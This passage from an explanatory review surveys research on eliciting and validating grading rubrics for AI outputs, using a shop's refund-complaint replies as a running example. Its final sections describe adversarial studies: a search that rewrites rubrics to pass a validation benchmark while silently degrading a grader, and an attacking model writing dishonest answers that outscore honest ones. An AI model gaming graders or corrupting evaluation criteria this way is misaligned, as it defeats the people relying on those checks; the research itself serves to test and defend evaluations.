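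Szymanski and colleagues propose dividing the work into stages. Experts would write criteria from the prompt alone, before any output can influence them, and review outputs later if the budget allows. Lay users would contribute while trying out the product. Language models, also without seeing outputs, would write routine checks that an output does what the prompt asks. They would also help people turn vague preferences into checkable statements. The researchers have not tried this workflow and did not test whether any group's criteria led to more accurate scores.

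The lay users in this study are more like the shop's customers than its owner. The owner knows the refund terms as a dietitian knows the limits on sugar, and both have little experience writing criteria for AI. Customers could say whether a reply is clear and kind, but they probably wouldn't think of a rule against refunds the shop doesn't owe.

### Model-written criteria on hard comparisons

In *RubricBench*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested whether criteria help a grader choose the better of two answers. They selected 1,147 pairs in which people had already marked the better answer and a careless grader could easily pick the other, for example because it was longer or looked more professional. For each request, two annotators independently wrote yes-or-no criteria without seeing the answers, and a senior reviewer combined their lists.

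The graders then judged the pairs with no rubric, with a rubric they had written, and with the human rubric. Guessing would be right half the time.

| Grader | No rubric | Its own rubric | Human rubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% |

All seven graders in this comparison were 22 to 28 points more accurate with human rubrics than with their own. GPT-4o-mini was more accurate with human rubrics than Gemini 3 Pro was with its own, so the models could apply many criteria that they did not include in their own rubrics.

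Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy stayed at about 58% even when it used more computation to revise its criteria repeatedly. Its accuracy rose to 75% with two criteria picked at random from each human rubric, and to 85% with eight.

Zhang and colleagues also compared the criteria themselves and found that five methods of generating rubrics recovered between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. More than half of each method's criteria matched no human criterion. In a sample of 574 human and 732 model criteria, 17.9% of the models' criteria received the lowest rating for necessity, compared with 10.1% of the human ones. A larger share of the models' criteria were also extremely strict (12.8% against 7.7%). The difference in unnecessary criteria is fairly small, so it probably does not explain a gap of more than 20 points by itself, and the missing criteria seem to matter more.

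One request in the collection asks for a program that converts database queries written in SQL into the form used by MongoDB in "all the cases", which is not realistic. The human rubric requires the answer to say so and to state which cases its code covers. The model's rubric assumes the request can be met and checks implementation details, such as whether the code uses a particular library that the user never mentioned. It therefore favors a partial program presented as complete over one presented with its limits.

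In another example, a user asks what the savings on 120,000 will be over 30 years but gives no interest rate. The human rubric rewards asking for the rate, while the model's rubric rewards correct arithmetic with an invented rate.

The shop's false refunds come from the same kind of mistake. A customer who asks how much money they will get back assumes the shop owes them a refund. A model that drafts criteria from this message may require the reply to name an amount. People can make this mistake too, as the owner did with the criterion "tells the customer what refund they will get".

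The gap would probably be a different size for a typical deployer. Zhang and colleagues chose pairs that mislead graders, and their human rubrics went through two annotators, a reviewer and further checks. A shop owner writing alone would have none of this support and would need a single list to cover every complaint. Newer models may also draft better criteria than the models tested.

Model-written criteria also depend on the information the model has about the task. In Gunjal and colleagues' medical experiment, a model's criteria matched physicians' only when the model based them on reference answers.

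### Giving the model better material

*RubricRAG* (Dhole, 2026) has a model write a rubric for each new medical question after showing it, as examples, the physician-written rubrics for the most similar questions. A grader then scored the same answers with the model's rubric and with the physicians' rubric. The correlation between the two sets of scores was 0.426 without examples, 0.466 with randomly chosen examples and 0.545 with similar ones. By one measure of similarity, the share of physicians' criteria that the model's rubric missed fell from 56% to 41%.

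One question came from a woman in labor at a rural health post that had no surgery unit. Without examples, the model wrote sensible but general criteria about urgency and transfer to a hospital. It left out working with the post's staff while waiting for transport, which the physicians had included. When given similar rubrics as examples, it wrote more specific criteria about preparing for the journey and monitoring the mother and baby. It also included redundant criteria, one giving points for recommending a transfer and another subtracting points for failing to recommend one. The physicians' rubric had a similar overlap.

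A single shop is unlikely to have a collection of good rubrics to search. *Rubricon*, a method that Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026), in *Rubricon*, describe, needs no human-written rubrics. It starts with example answers from a stronger and a weaker model and calculates, for each criterion,

edge = share of the stronger model's answers that pass − share of the weaker model's answers that pass

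If four of five strong answers and one of three weak answers pass, the edge is 0.80 − 0.33 = 0.47. The method then works as follows:

1. A model writes five rubrics, and the program keeps the one with the highest average edge.
2. The model adds criteria from the other four drafts and from any requirement in the prompt that the rubric doesn't cover. It also writes deliberately bad answers, as well as answers meant to satisfy every criterion. A reviewer that has not seen the rubric looks for faults in them, and these lead to further criteria.
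3. The program removes criteria with a clearly negative edge and those that a weak or evasive answer could satisfy.

Tkachenko and colleagues used each rubric to rank answers from eight models and compared the result with the ranking from an expert's rubric. The rank correlation, averaged over four task collections, was 0.359 for a single draft, 0.408 after one round of adding and removing criteria, and 0.428 after two. The best competing method reached 0.393. Within the first round, the largest improvement, from 0.362 to 0.388, came from using the deliberately bad answers.

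These rubrics are still far from reproducing the experts' rankings. On RubricBench, Rubricon's scores were higher for the answer people preferred in 59.8% of pairs, excluding pairs with close scores. Tkachenko and colleagues recommend that experts always review the generated rubric. They say this still takes much less time than writing one from scratch.

Treating the stronger model as the standard is risky when both models lack the same information. A reviewer that sees only a complaint and a reply cannot tell whether the shop owes the refund. If the stronger model invented refunds more often, a criterion against inventing refunds would have a negative edge, and the program could delete it. The owner should therefore supply the refund terms, which the method can use as reference material.

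Some of the information a model needs may not be in any document. *Rubric Spans are Label Representations* (2026) compares human and generated rubrics for scoring students' short answers. In one set, the human rubric focused on how many scientific questions a student had raised and whether they showed variation. The model's rubric, written without information about what the assignment was meant to teach, emphasized depth of understanding and particular biological concepts. A model drafting criteria for the shop could likewise have the refund terms but no information that the owner would give up a small profit to keep a regular customer.

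### What people keep when they edit a draft

A model's draft can still help someone who would otherwise have to write criteria from scratch. It is quick and concrete, and it covers topics that people skip. In Szymanski and colleagues' math tasks, models wrote an average of 4.2 criteria about mathematical concepts before seeing any answers, compared with 0.8 for teachers and none for lay users. Correcting a draft may also be easier than recalling everything, since students in Bond and colleagues' study recognized many objectives they had failed to write down. Tools such as EvalGen suggest criteria for users to edit.

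The benefit of having a model draft criteria depends on how carefully people edit them. In *Exploring the Reliability of Large Language Models as Customized Evaluators* (Li, Cui and colleagues, 2023), three researchers with experience in text generation reviewed criteria written by GPT-3.5-Turbo. They could approve, improve or delete each criterion and add missing ones. For 252 varied instructions, they approved 16% of the criteria and deleted 79%. They approved more than half for two narrower tasks, answering questions and writing stories. For a brief description of period dramas, they deleted criteria about creativity and tone and added one about being concise.

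*Who's Keeping Score?* found that eight experts in health care, law, education and AI evaluation were much more accepting of the criteria in the scoring tool Attune. They mostly agreed with the criteria and deleted only a few that were redundant or too specific, such as one that applied to a single lease. They also added some, including one for age, because losing blood is more dangerous for a child than for an adult. Several wanted to change what a criterion meant instead of keeping or deleting it. One participant spent time working out what the model was counting under "Number of Relevant Examples".

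Attune's criteria may have been better, since the tool derives them by comparing the texts to be scored. The reviewing procedure could also explain some of the difference. Li and colleagues' experts had to judge every criterion, whereas Attune's users could leave one alone without deciding whether it was necessary. *Who's Keeping Score?* leaves measuring overreliance to future work, so it does not show how many criteria people accepted without reading them properly.

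Three participants added criteria of their own, saw that none of the texts met them, and felt reassured that Attune's list was complete. That was a weak reason to trust the list. The shop owner would still need the criterion "promises a refund that the terms rule out" even if it matched none of the first hundred replies, because optimization can make a rare fault common.

### Anchoring on the draft

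A draft may also make its own gaps harder to notice. Li and colleagues' experts reviewed a model's list and judged that at most about 3% of criteria were missing on any task. RubricBench's annotators wrote their criteria without a draft, and the models' rubrics lacked nearly half of those criteria or more. The tasks and models were different, so the comparison proves little, but anchoring would produce this pattern. Bond and colleagues' students also missed more objectives when they had read a few samples first.

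The more direct evidence is about labels, not criteria. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025) reports that crowdworkers anchored on a model's suggestions when labeling text in a subjective task. It leaves for later research whether people with specialist knowledge would anchor less.

Li and colleagues found a related effect when people edited a model's draft evaluations instead of writing their own. Agreement between the evaluators rose from 0.64 to 0.71 on a scale where 1 is perfect, but the researchers warn that the drafts may have suppressed some of their own views. That could be acceptable when several people need to apply one shared standard, but it is a loss for the shop owner, whose rubric is supposed to express their own view.

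A language model can comment on a person's draft instead of writing the first one. In *iRULER*, Bai, Muller and colleagues (2026) had 36 people at a university, mostly students, fill in a blank rubric while a model criticized their work. The rubrics averaged 86.3 out of 100 when the feedback explained each score and suggested improvements, 79.7 when it gave scores without explanations, and 78.4 when it consisted of general written comments.

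A language model also awarded these final scores, using the same standards as the feedback, so the participants may partly have learned to write what the model scores highly. The standards covered how well the criteria fit the task, how clearly the levels differed and how precise the wording was. From this feedback, the shop owner could learn that "professional" is vague, but not that the shop owes nothing on a three-year-old kettle. The experiment did not include a group that started from a model's draft, so it cannot show which order works better.

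### When the same model drafts and grades

A deployer might use one model, or two from the same family, to draft the criteria and apply them. The same oversight could then affect both steps. For example, if the drafting model fails to account for the possibility that a customer is owed nothing, the draft will lack a criterion for that case, and a grader with the same oversight will not detect the omission.

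In RubricBench, each model graded with criteria it had written, and the same models did far better with human criteria, so most of the loss came from the drafting. Switching to another company's grader would not restore a missing criterion, though it might expose a vague one. A grader from the same model family as the drafter may interpret "an appropriate solution" as the drafter did, so the verdicts look consistent even if the owner meant something else. This risk is plausible, but RubricBench did not measure it because it did not pair drafters and graders from different families.

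Asking the same model for another draft is unlikely to add much. Li and colleagues had GPT-3.5-Turbo write criteria ten times for each task and found that the lists were very similar. When Zhang and colleagues increased the number of rubrics that GPT-4o-mini drew on from 4 to 32, its accuracy fell from 48.0% to 46.8%. An employee, or a model from another company, is more likely to add something new.

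It is probably safest for the shop owner to write a list of criteria alone first, then have a model draft its own from the refund terms without seeing that list. The owner can then keep, change or delete each of the model's criteria. Criteria that only the owner listed deserve particular care, because a model is least likely to supply them later.

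## Examples, comparisons and questions in place of free text

A shop owner who writes a list alone or edits a model's draft still has to think in terms of criteria. Many people find it easier to judge whether they would send a particular reply. The owner can instead label replies as good or bad, choose the better of two, or answer a model's questions, and let a model write the criteria.

### Three ways to build a personal filter

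*End User Authoring of Personalized Content Classifiers* (Wang, Yurechko and colleagues, 2024) compared labeling examples with writing rules or prompts. Each of 37 non-programmers first labeled 100 online comments according to whether they personally wanted a filter to catch them, and these labels became the standard for that person's filters. Participants then had up to 15 minutes to build a filter with each of three tools. One trained a classifier on examples they labeled, one applied rules they wrote, and one gave their prompt to a language model.

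Precision is the share of caught comments that the person wanted caught. Recall is the share of comments the person wanted caught that the filter did catch, so it corresponds to coverage. F1 is the harmonic mean of the two. Wang and colleagues report how far apart the methods were, not an average for each one:

| | Prompting compared with labeling | Prompting compared with rules |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | +0.074 (not significant) | −0.023 (not significant) |
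| Recall | +0.205 | +0.232 |
| F1 | +0.141 | +0.105 |

If a participant wanted to catch 40 of the 100 comments, a recall difference of 0.205 means the prompted filter caught about eight more of them than the filter trained on labels. Prompting did not reliably reduce false alarms. It probably caught more of the unwanted comments because a sentence such as "insults aimed at immigrants" covers wordings that don't appear in any rule or labeled example.

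On average, prompts reached 95% of their best F1 within five minutes and 95% of their best recall within seven. Participants had trouble refining all three kinds of filter. To improve their prompts, some added example comments, and others wrote prompts that resembled rules.

Prompting scored best, but participants did not always prefer it. They found labeling easiest when a preference was intuitive but ill-defined. For example, someone can recognize a hurtful joke but be unable to explain why it is hurtful.

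The experiment may overstate how well prompting works, because all participants had judged 100 comments before writing anything, and people often discover their criteria while judging. An owner who writes a rubric before reading any replies would not have that help. The scores also do not reflect a drawback of labeling, which produced a trained classifier and no text, so participants could not read the filter to find out why it was wrong.

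### From labels to written criteria

Wang, Yurechko and Zhang (2025), in *Promptimizer*, describe a follow-up tool that turns labels into text. The user supplies a short description and labels for about 20 comments. The tool returns an overall description, a list of criteria for what to catch, a second list for what not to catch, and four examples. It works as follows:

1. A model classifies each comment five times, with the comments in a different order each time. The tool asks the user to label comments on which the model gave different answers.
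2. The model suggests why it got some of the labeled comments wrong, and the tool groups similar explanations.
3. For each group, the model proposes a small change, which either adds a criterion to one of the two lists or edits an existing one.
4. The tool tests these changes on the labeled comments and shows the best ones to the user, who decides which to accept.

Users can also start from a single mistake that bothers them and correct the model's explanation of it.

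Sixteen social media users, mostly graduate students, made filters for comments about politics or food. After three rounds of changes, the filters they had steered classified 63.8% of 100 held-out comments correctly, up from 57.0%. An automatic method that started from the same filters and used only the labels reached 63.0%. The comparison is more trustworthy than the absolute figures, because the table that reports them is inconsistent. It gives the steered filters an average precision of 0.717, an average recall of 0.599 and an average F1 of 0.756, but the average F1 cannot exceed the mean of average precision and average recall, which is 0.658.

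All 16 participants preferred steering, although they found it mentally demanding. One reason was that their labels were not final. While refining a filter, one participant realized that some earlier labels were wrong and changed them, whereas the automatic method would have kept fitting the old ones. The test could not measure any benefit from such changes, because participants had labeled the 100 test comments before building any filters. In a separate three-week trial, all ten YouTube creators built filters for comments on their own videos.

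Labels can also miss a whole kind of case. Suppose that 5% of the shop's replies invent a refund and that the owner notices half of these. If the owner labels 20 replies chosen at random, there is a 60% chance that none of the labels will count against an invented refund. Asking the owner about replies that the model grades inconsistently can reveal vague criteria, but it is less likely to reveal missing ones. If the criteria don't cover refund terms, the model will probably approve an invented refund all five times, and the tool then won't ask about it.

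### Letting a model conduct the interview

A model can also ask about wants directly. Li, Tamkin and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models*, tested a simple procedure:

1. The model receives a short description of the decision, such as which articles to recommend to someone.
2. It asks a question that should be informative and easy to answer.
3. The user replies in their own words, at any length.
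4. The model reads the conversation so far and asks another question, until five minutes have passed.
5. A model reads the whole transcript and predicts the user's judgments on new cases.

The researchers tried three kinds of question, which the shop could adapt:

| Kind of question | Example from the study, on valid email addresses | Possible question for the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Edge case | Should the form accept user.name+alias@example.co.uk? | A customer wants a refund on a three-year-old kettle, and the reply promises $40. Would you send it? |
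| Yes or no | Should there be a specific limit on length? | May a reply ever offer money that the terms don't require? |
| Open | What do you think about numbers and capital letters? | What do you check before you answer a complaint? |

The study had 388 participants, with 20 to 30 for each combination of topic and method. The topics were email addresses, which articles people wanted to read, and when it is ethical to steal a loaf of bread. For comparison, some participants wrote a paragraph about their preferences instead of answering questions, and others, on the article topic only, labeled articles.

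The model's score was the probability it assigned to the user's actual answer. A model that gives "yes" a probability of 0.8 scores 0.8 if the user says yes and 0.2 if the user says no. After five minutes, interviews had improved this score more than written paragraphs in six of ten comparisons. When the researchers also gave credit for learning quickly, interviews did better in seven of ten. Yes-or-no questions did better than paragraphs on every topic, though on the bread question the difference could be due to chance. Participants generally found answering questions no more demanding than writing, and often less.

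The best kind of question depended on the topic. For articles, open questions worked significantly better than labeling. For email addresses, only questions about edge cases worked significantly better than asking nothing, and written paragraphs made the predictions slightly worse. One participant wrote that "an email address should finish with .com or co.uk" but later accepted an address ending in .edu, an omission that a question about an edge case would have caught.

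An interviewer might also influence what people think. Li and colleagues compared people whom the model had interviewed with people who had written paragraphs, looking at the share of each group that said yes to each case. They saw no general shift, but this method would have missed individual changes that cancelled out.

An interview produces a transcript, which someone still has to turn into criteria. The study tested predictions made from the transcript, so it doesn't show how much a short rubric would lose. It also used GPT-4, and current models probably ask better questions.

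Later work has done little to test interviews on people who don't yet know what they want. *Asking Clarifying Questions for Preference Elicitation With Large Language Models* (2025) presents a model trained to ask up to ten questions, but its evaluation uses a simulated user that looks up each answer in a written profile and answers "No Preference" if the profile has none. The evaluation therefore can't cover wants that a person hasn't noticed, which are the shop owner's main difficulty. *LLMREI* (2025) used real people, but they were students playing the customer in prepared software projects, who had less at stake than an owner.

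An owner may also answer with an unclear word. *Let Me Clarify* (2026) argues that tools for building criteria usually assume the user can state a criterion, and it addresses the earlier question of whether a description is definite enough to measure. If the owner says that replies should feel "warm", the model should ask for an example of a reply that does and one that doesn't before asking how many points warmth deserves.

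### Principles inferred from choices

Choosing the better of two outputs requires no writing and no fixed standard. Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, describe a method that turns such choices into text. The name comes from constitutional AI, in which developers write a list of principles (a constitution) and a model gives feedback according to it. The inverse method starts from the feedback and works back to a list:

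1. A model reads each pair and the person's choice, and suggests principles that would explain the choice, such as "select the more polite output".
2. A program groups principles that mean nearly the same thing.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. A model applies each remaining principle to every pair, and records whether the principle favors the first output, favors the second or is irrelevant.
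5. The program removes principles that do not help to predict the choices, and by default those relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. It ranks the rest by correct predictions minus incorrect ones and keeps the top few.

In one test, the researchers inferred principles from 65 of people's choices between answers to general instructions, then tested whether the principles helped GPT-4o predict 65 others. They did not, because GPT-4o's predictions already matched most of the choices without them. The researchers then reversed every choice, so that the answer people had liked less counted as the preferred one. GPT-4o's predictions matched 27% of the reversed choices without principles and 66% with them. Inferred principles can therefore lead a model to apply preferences it would not apply by default, which matters to a deployer with unusual requirements.

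Findeis and colleagues also inferred three principles for each of two users, from only 9 choices by one and 12 by the other. Each set helped predict the choices it was inferred from but did not transfer well to the other user's choices. There were too few choices to hold any back for testing, so it is unknown whether the principles would have predicted either user's next choice.

A larger test gave modest results. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) used six models and three collections of choices, inferring each list of 30 principles from 520 to 800 choices. The lists predicted an average of 64.5% of held-out choices, compared with 50% for guessing. An improved method, which discards weak principles early and rewrites others using examples where they fail, reached 65.5%. These collections combine the choices of many people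 who may disagree, so one consistent owner might be easier to predict, though few owners would make 500 comparisons.

A list of principles also leaves part of the decision to whoever applies it. It does not specify which principle wins when two favor different outputs. Clifford and colleagues compared a model that read the whole list with a simple majority vote of the principles, and the two methods chose the same output 73% of the time (78% with the improved method). Models also interpret individual principles differently. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 72% of the time on which output it favored, compared with about 81% for the same model asked twice. An owner who approves inferred criteria should therefore check them with the grader that will use them.

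### Rules that fit the choices without being the reason

A principle can predict a person's choices well and still have nothing to do with why they made them. In Clifford and colleagues' work, two models inferred lists of principles from the same conversations. The lists predicted 65.7% and 66.0% of held-out choices, so accuracy alone gives no reason to prefer either, but their content differed. Many principles on the first list were about relationships and understanding the user's concern, while the second favored inviting the user to say more and giving practical advice, for instance about cash flow.

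Length is a common problem when criteria are inferred from people's choices. Findeis and colleagues found that the principle of choosing the "overly lengthy" response matched about 57% of choices in two large collections and was relevant to about 97% of the pairs. The people who made those choices probably didn't mean to reward wordiness. *JudgmentBench* (2026) reports that, under one assumption about the effect of length, about 66% of human annotators' preference advantage above chance was associated with length. This does not prove a bias, because longer work may be better. But a rubric needs to separate length from the qualities that make longer work better. Suppose the shop owner prefers certain replies because they explain the repair terms, which also makes them longer. A model may infer the criterion "gives more detail", and a system optimized for that criterion can earn the points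 with padding.

Asking people why they prefer one output narrows the possible explanations for their choice. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), 16 annotators chose between pairs of long reports and gave the main reason for each choice in one to three sentences, but wrote no criteria. The guidelines encouraged them to spend 10 to 15 minutes on each pair, so 20 pairs would take between three and five hours. Comparing short replies to customers would take less time. Reasons can also be wrong, because explaining a preference can change it.

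Another check is to show people the inferred criteria. In *PREFINE* (2025), a system for writing personalized stories, participants rated how well a generated rubric reflected their own criteria. A high rating is some evidence that the rubric is right, but people easily accept a plausible description of themselves. As a stricter test, the owner could choose between two replies that the competing explanations would rank differently, such as a short reply that explains the repair terms and a long one that does not. If the owner picks the short one, "gives more detail" is the wrong criterion.

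The inverse method can also miss rare but serious faults. Suppose again that one complaint in ten comes from a customer who is owed nothing, and that half of the replies to these customers invent a refund. If the owner compares two independent replies to each complaint, only 5% of pairs will contain one reply that invents a refund and one that doesn't. Even if the owner always chooses the one that doesn't, the method would discard a principle against invented refunds, because by default it drops any principle relevant to fewer than 10% of pairs. The owner would have to lower that limit or deliberately include more of these complaints.

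A model can also do the comparing. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* uses this method to add criteria during training. For each prompt, the model compares eight pairs of answers and writes roughly eight weighted criteria. One example is about testing for carbon dioxide with limewater, which turns milky. The original rubric gives full marks to an answer that adds an accurate but irrelevant remark about solubility, and comparing answers can expose this flaw. But the user supplies only the first rubric and makes no choices, so the added criteria reflect the differences the model treats as important. A model that hasn't been given the refund terms might well add a criterion that rewards the more generous refund.

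### Using choices to set weights

Choices are also useful when the owner has good criteria but cannot say how much each one should count. Pan and colleagues, who studied conflicts that a rubric does not resolve, tested a way to infer weights from one, two, four or eight choices per person. Each choice has to be between two outputs that are each better on at least one criterion, because an output that was better on every criterion would win under any positive weights, and the choice would reveal nothing about them.

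Suppose the shop has criteria for apologizing, offering a next step, and being honest about refunds, with weights *a*, *n* and *r* that add up to 1. The owner prefers a reply that is only honest about refunds to one that only apologizes, so

*r* > *a*

The owner also prefers the honest reply to one that apologizes and offers a next step, so

*r* > *a* + *n*

Since *a* + *n* = 1 − *r*, honesty about refunds must have more than half of the total weight. The owner learned this from two choices and would have found it hard to state as a number.

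Sometimes no set of weights fits all of the owner's choices. If the owner later prefers a reply that only apologizes over one that is only honest about refunds, *a* must be larger than *r*, which the first choice ruled out. The owner may have been careless or changed their mind, a criterion may be missing, or the value of one quality may depend on another, which fixed weights cannot express. Even weights that fit every choice may be wrong for new outputs, and Pan and colleagues conclude that they need a separate check against further judgments.

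### Matching the method to the preference

No study has compared all of these methods on one person's rubric, so the matches below are partly inferences.

| Kind of preference | Method that suits it | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to recognize but hard to describe | Label outputs, then edit the criteria a model writes from the labels | A tone that calms an angry customer |
| A rule with uncertain limits | Judge edge cases that a model invents | Whether to replace an item one day after the warranty ends |
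| Broad or only partly worked out | Answer open questions, then check the criteria on real outputs | What regular customers should get that others don't |
| A trade-off between known criteria | Choose between outputs that are each better on something | A short reply or a complete one |
| A firm rule the owner can already state | Write it down | No promise of money that the terms rule out |

The owner can write the rule in the last row as a sentence in a few seconds, so it doesn't need to be inferred from examples. There is a good chance that twenty labeled replies would include no invented refund, and hundreds of comparisons might yield a principle that the software then discards. If the owner has not thought of the rule, an edge case about an old kettle would probably bring it to mind faster than labeling ordinary replies.

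## Checking and strengthening criteria before optimization

Careful reading and the measures that Aich and colleagues calculated can both reveal a vague word or a misplaced weight in a rubric. Neither shows whether the scores match what the shop owner thinks of actual replies. The owner has to check that by personally grading some replies and comparing those grades with the scores before the scores are used to select replies or train a model.

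### Agreement with the owner's own grades

Coverage and the false failure rate, the two measures EvalGen reports, suit this comparison better than the overall share of matching grades. Suppose 5% of replies falsely promise a refund, the rest are good, and a rubric passes every reply. The rubric matches the owner's grades 95% of the time but catches none of the false promises.

The result also depends on which replies the owner grades. If a fault occurs in a share *f* of replies, a random sample of *n* replies contains no example of it with probability

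(1 − *f*)ⁿ

| Share of replies with the fault | Absent from 30 replies | Absent from 100 | Absent from 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 21% | 0.6% | under 0.1% |
| 2% | 55% | 13% | 0.2% |
| 1% | 74% | 37% | 5% |
| 0.1% | 97% | 90% | 74% |

If 5% of replies have a fault, there is a 21% chance that a sample of 30 will contain no example of it. The owner would need to check 59 replies to bring this chance below 5%. An owner who finds no fault in 30 replies can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 10% of all replies have it.

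Choosing which complaints to test helps more than reading more replies. With the rates assumed earlier (the shop owes nothing in one complaint out of ten, half of the replies to these invent a refund, and the owner notices half of those), an owner who reads 30 random replies has a 53% chance of noticing at least one invented refund. An owner who reads ten replies to complaints where the shop owes nothing has a 94% chance. But the owner has to know that these complaints are risky before choosing them, so a random sample is still useful for finding problems nobody expected.

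### Tools for comparing grades

*MetricMate*, by Gebreegziabher, Chiang and colleagues, describes a tool for this kind of comparison. The user uploads a model's outputs and drags them into groups, such as good and bad, and a language model suggests what sets the groups apart. The user can then break a broad criterion into narrower statements, so that "friendly" might become "uses a greeting". Under each statement, the tool shows sample outputs that the grader passed or failed. A user who disagrees can reword the statement and see the new verdicts, or overturn a verdict directly. The grader then receives the sample verdicts, including any corrections, as examples when it grades the remaining outputs.

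Those answers are no longer a fair test of the grader because it has already seen them. The owner should keep some graded replies out of the tool and use them for a final check.

Before building the tool, the researchers watched four software professionals and two doctoral students write criteria for a chatbot that questions hospital patients. The participants could easily point to bad replies but struggled to say what was wrong with them. They also disagreed with one another. One wanted the chatbot to skip the small talk, while two others saw it as empathy. The researchers have not yet tested whether the finished tool leads to better criteria.

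In *EvalAssist*, Ashktorab, Johnson and colleagues (2024) tested a finished tool with 15 practitioners at one company who had evaluated models before. The tool shows the grade a user expects next to the grader's verdict, with an explanation. Each participant completed six tasks involving summaries of a news article, invitations to an office party and answers from a human resources chatbot. The grader judged outputs one at a time in half of the tasks and compared them in pairs in the other half. Participants stopped when they were satisfied with their criteria.

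The study measured how often participants ran the grader, how much they agreed with it, how much they trusted it, how helpful they found its explanations and how demanding the work was. When the grader judged outputs one at a time, participants ran it more often and found its explanations more helpful. Trust did not differ detectably between the two methods.

These measurements do not show whether the criteria would work on new outputs, and the researchers saw signs that some would not. Participants kept making their criteria more specific, until some criteria fit the summaries of one article but not those of others. Some participants read the grader's explanations and then changed the grades they had expected, while others switched to a different grader. All of these changes can raise agreement without improving the criteria.

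The owner is sometimes right to change a grade after seeing the grader's verdict. One participant said the grader had applied a criterion more accurately than the participant had. To keep track of such changes, the owner can write down every grade before seeing the verdicts and note the reason for any later correction.

### Edits that pass the check and still do harm

A rubric that yields grades matching human judgments on one set of outputs can fail to do so on another. *When Rubrics Backfire* (2026) reports that natural-looking edits to a rubric preserved a grader's accuracy on the benchmark used for validation but cut it by up to 27.9 percentage points on the kind of request the rubric was intended for. Ding, Pang and colleagues (2026) describe the experiments in detail in *Rubrics as an Attack Surface*.

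A grader used a rubric to pick the better of two answers, and the researchers measured its accuracy by comparing its choices with people's. A second model rewrote the rubric many times, and the search kept rewrites that did well on the benchmark and badly on the target. In the worst case, where the grader had to pick the less harmful answer, accuracy rose from 68.6% to 70.6% on the benchmark but fell from 82.6% to 54.7% on the target, which is not much better than guessing. In blind comparisons, human judges still tended to prefer the edited rubrics to the originals.

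The edits changed what the grader emphasized. One was an instruction to favor answers that engaged less with a harmful premise. When a user asked a chatbot whether it cheats at games, the grader then chose a bare "no" over an answer that also explained why cheating is unfair.

The drop of 27.9 points came from a deliberate search in which the researchers gave the rewriting model correctly judged target examples labeled as mistakes, so it doesn't show the usual effect of ordinary editing. When they refined rubrics using only the benchmark, target accuracy changed by between +2.4 and −4.7 points across four pairs of data sets. Even this may overstate the danger, because they picked the final rubric for every method using the same rule, which favored low accuracy on the target.

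The usual precautions did not reliably undo the damage. In the worst case, the drop was still 25.3 points when the grader was given correct examples and 25.7 points when three graders took a majority vote. Requiring the rubric to pass a second benchmark made no difference in that case, but it reduced the drop in another case from 9.5 points to 4.3.

The shop owner could make a similar mistake without any search. Suppose the owner tests the rubric only on complaints where the shop owes a refund, and adds the criterion "keeps to what the customer asked". Replies to those complaints become crisper. But when a customer asks for a refund on a three-year-old kettle, the new criterion counts against a reply that offers a repair, because the customer didn't ask for one. The owner should keep a set of graded replies to every common kind of complaint and run the rubric on all of them after each edit,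 even a small one.

### Answers written to beat the rubric

Adversarial testing looks for weaknesses that ordinary replies may not expose, by having a person or a model write bad outputs that score well.

Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, tested model-written rubrics in this way. They prepared 169 tasks, each with a question and a small set of documents that cannot support the answer the question demands. An honest answer has to say so. For each task they also wrote a certificate, a list of what an honest answer must say and must not claim. The test has four steps:

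1. A model writes a rubric from the question and the documents, without seeing the certificate.
2. An attacking model reads the rubric and writes an answer designed to score as high as possible.
3. A grader uses the rubric to score this answer and an honest one.
4. A verifier checks the attacker's answer against the certificate.

The rubric fails if the attacker's answer violates the certificate and scores at least as high as the honest one.

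One question asked for a single probability that the drug ivermectin prevents COVID-19. The documents reported no trials of prevention, so they gave no basis for an estimate. The generated rubric offered 20 of its 100 points for answering "0.0%", even though a lack of trials does not show that the drug has no effect. The attacker gave that answer and scored 100. The honest answer, that the documents did not support an estimate, scored 36.

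The researchers tested rubrics from eleven models on 150 of the tasks and on 45 hard ones. They chose the hard tasks because rubrics from at least two of three reference models had failed on them. The table includes five of these models and two fixed rubrics.

| Source of the rubric | Failures on 150 tasks | Failures on 45 hard tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 8% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 10% | 42% |
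| GPT-5.5 | 15% | 67% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 18% | 98% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 26% | 82% |
| Generic rubric that rewards decisive answers | no result | 64% |
| Rubric based on the certificate | no result | 0% |

On the hard tasks, seven of the eleven models wrote rubrics that failed more often than the crude generic one. Qin and colleagues suggest that an attacker can learn from a detailed criterion, such as "state the threshold", which unsupported claim to make. Telling the models to reward faithful use of the evidence lowered the failure rate for Sonnet 5 from 67% to 49%. The smaller improvements for two other models could be due to chance.

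Rubrics from three Claude models failed on 52% to 60% of the tasks where the evidence was insufficient, but on none where the documents contradicted the question's premise. If this carries over to the shop, a model that has the refund terms should write a sound rubric for the three-year-old kettle. It would be more likely to write a faulty one for a customer who has lost the receipt, because an honest reply has to say that the shop can't tell yet whether it owes a refund.

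The exact failure rates are uncertain because they depend on the verifier. Three verifiers gave failure rates of 33%, 67% and 76% for the same rubrics, attacks and scores. The 0% failure rate for certificate-based rubrics is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the verifier used the same certificates.

A deliberate attack is also harder on a rubric than ordinary selection. In a smaller test on 18 hard tasks, a model that had not seen the rubric wrote five answers to each question, and the answer with the highest rubric score was selected. The selected answer was honest in all 13 tasks where at least one answer was honest, and the other five tasks had no honest answer to select.

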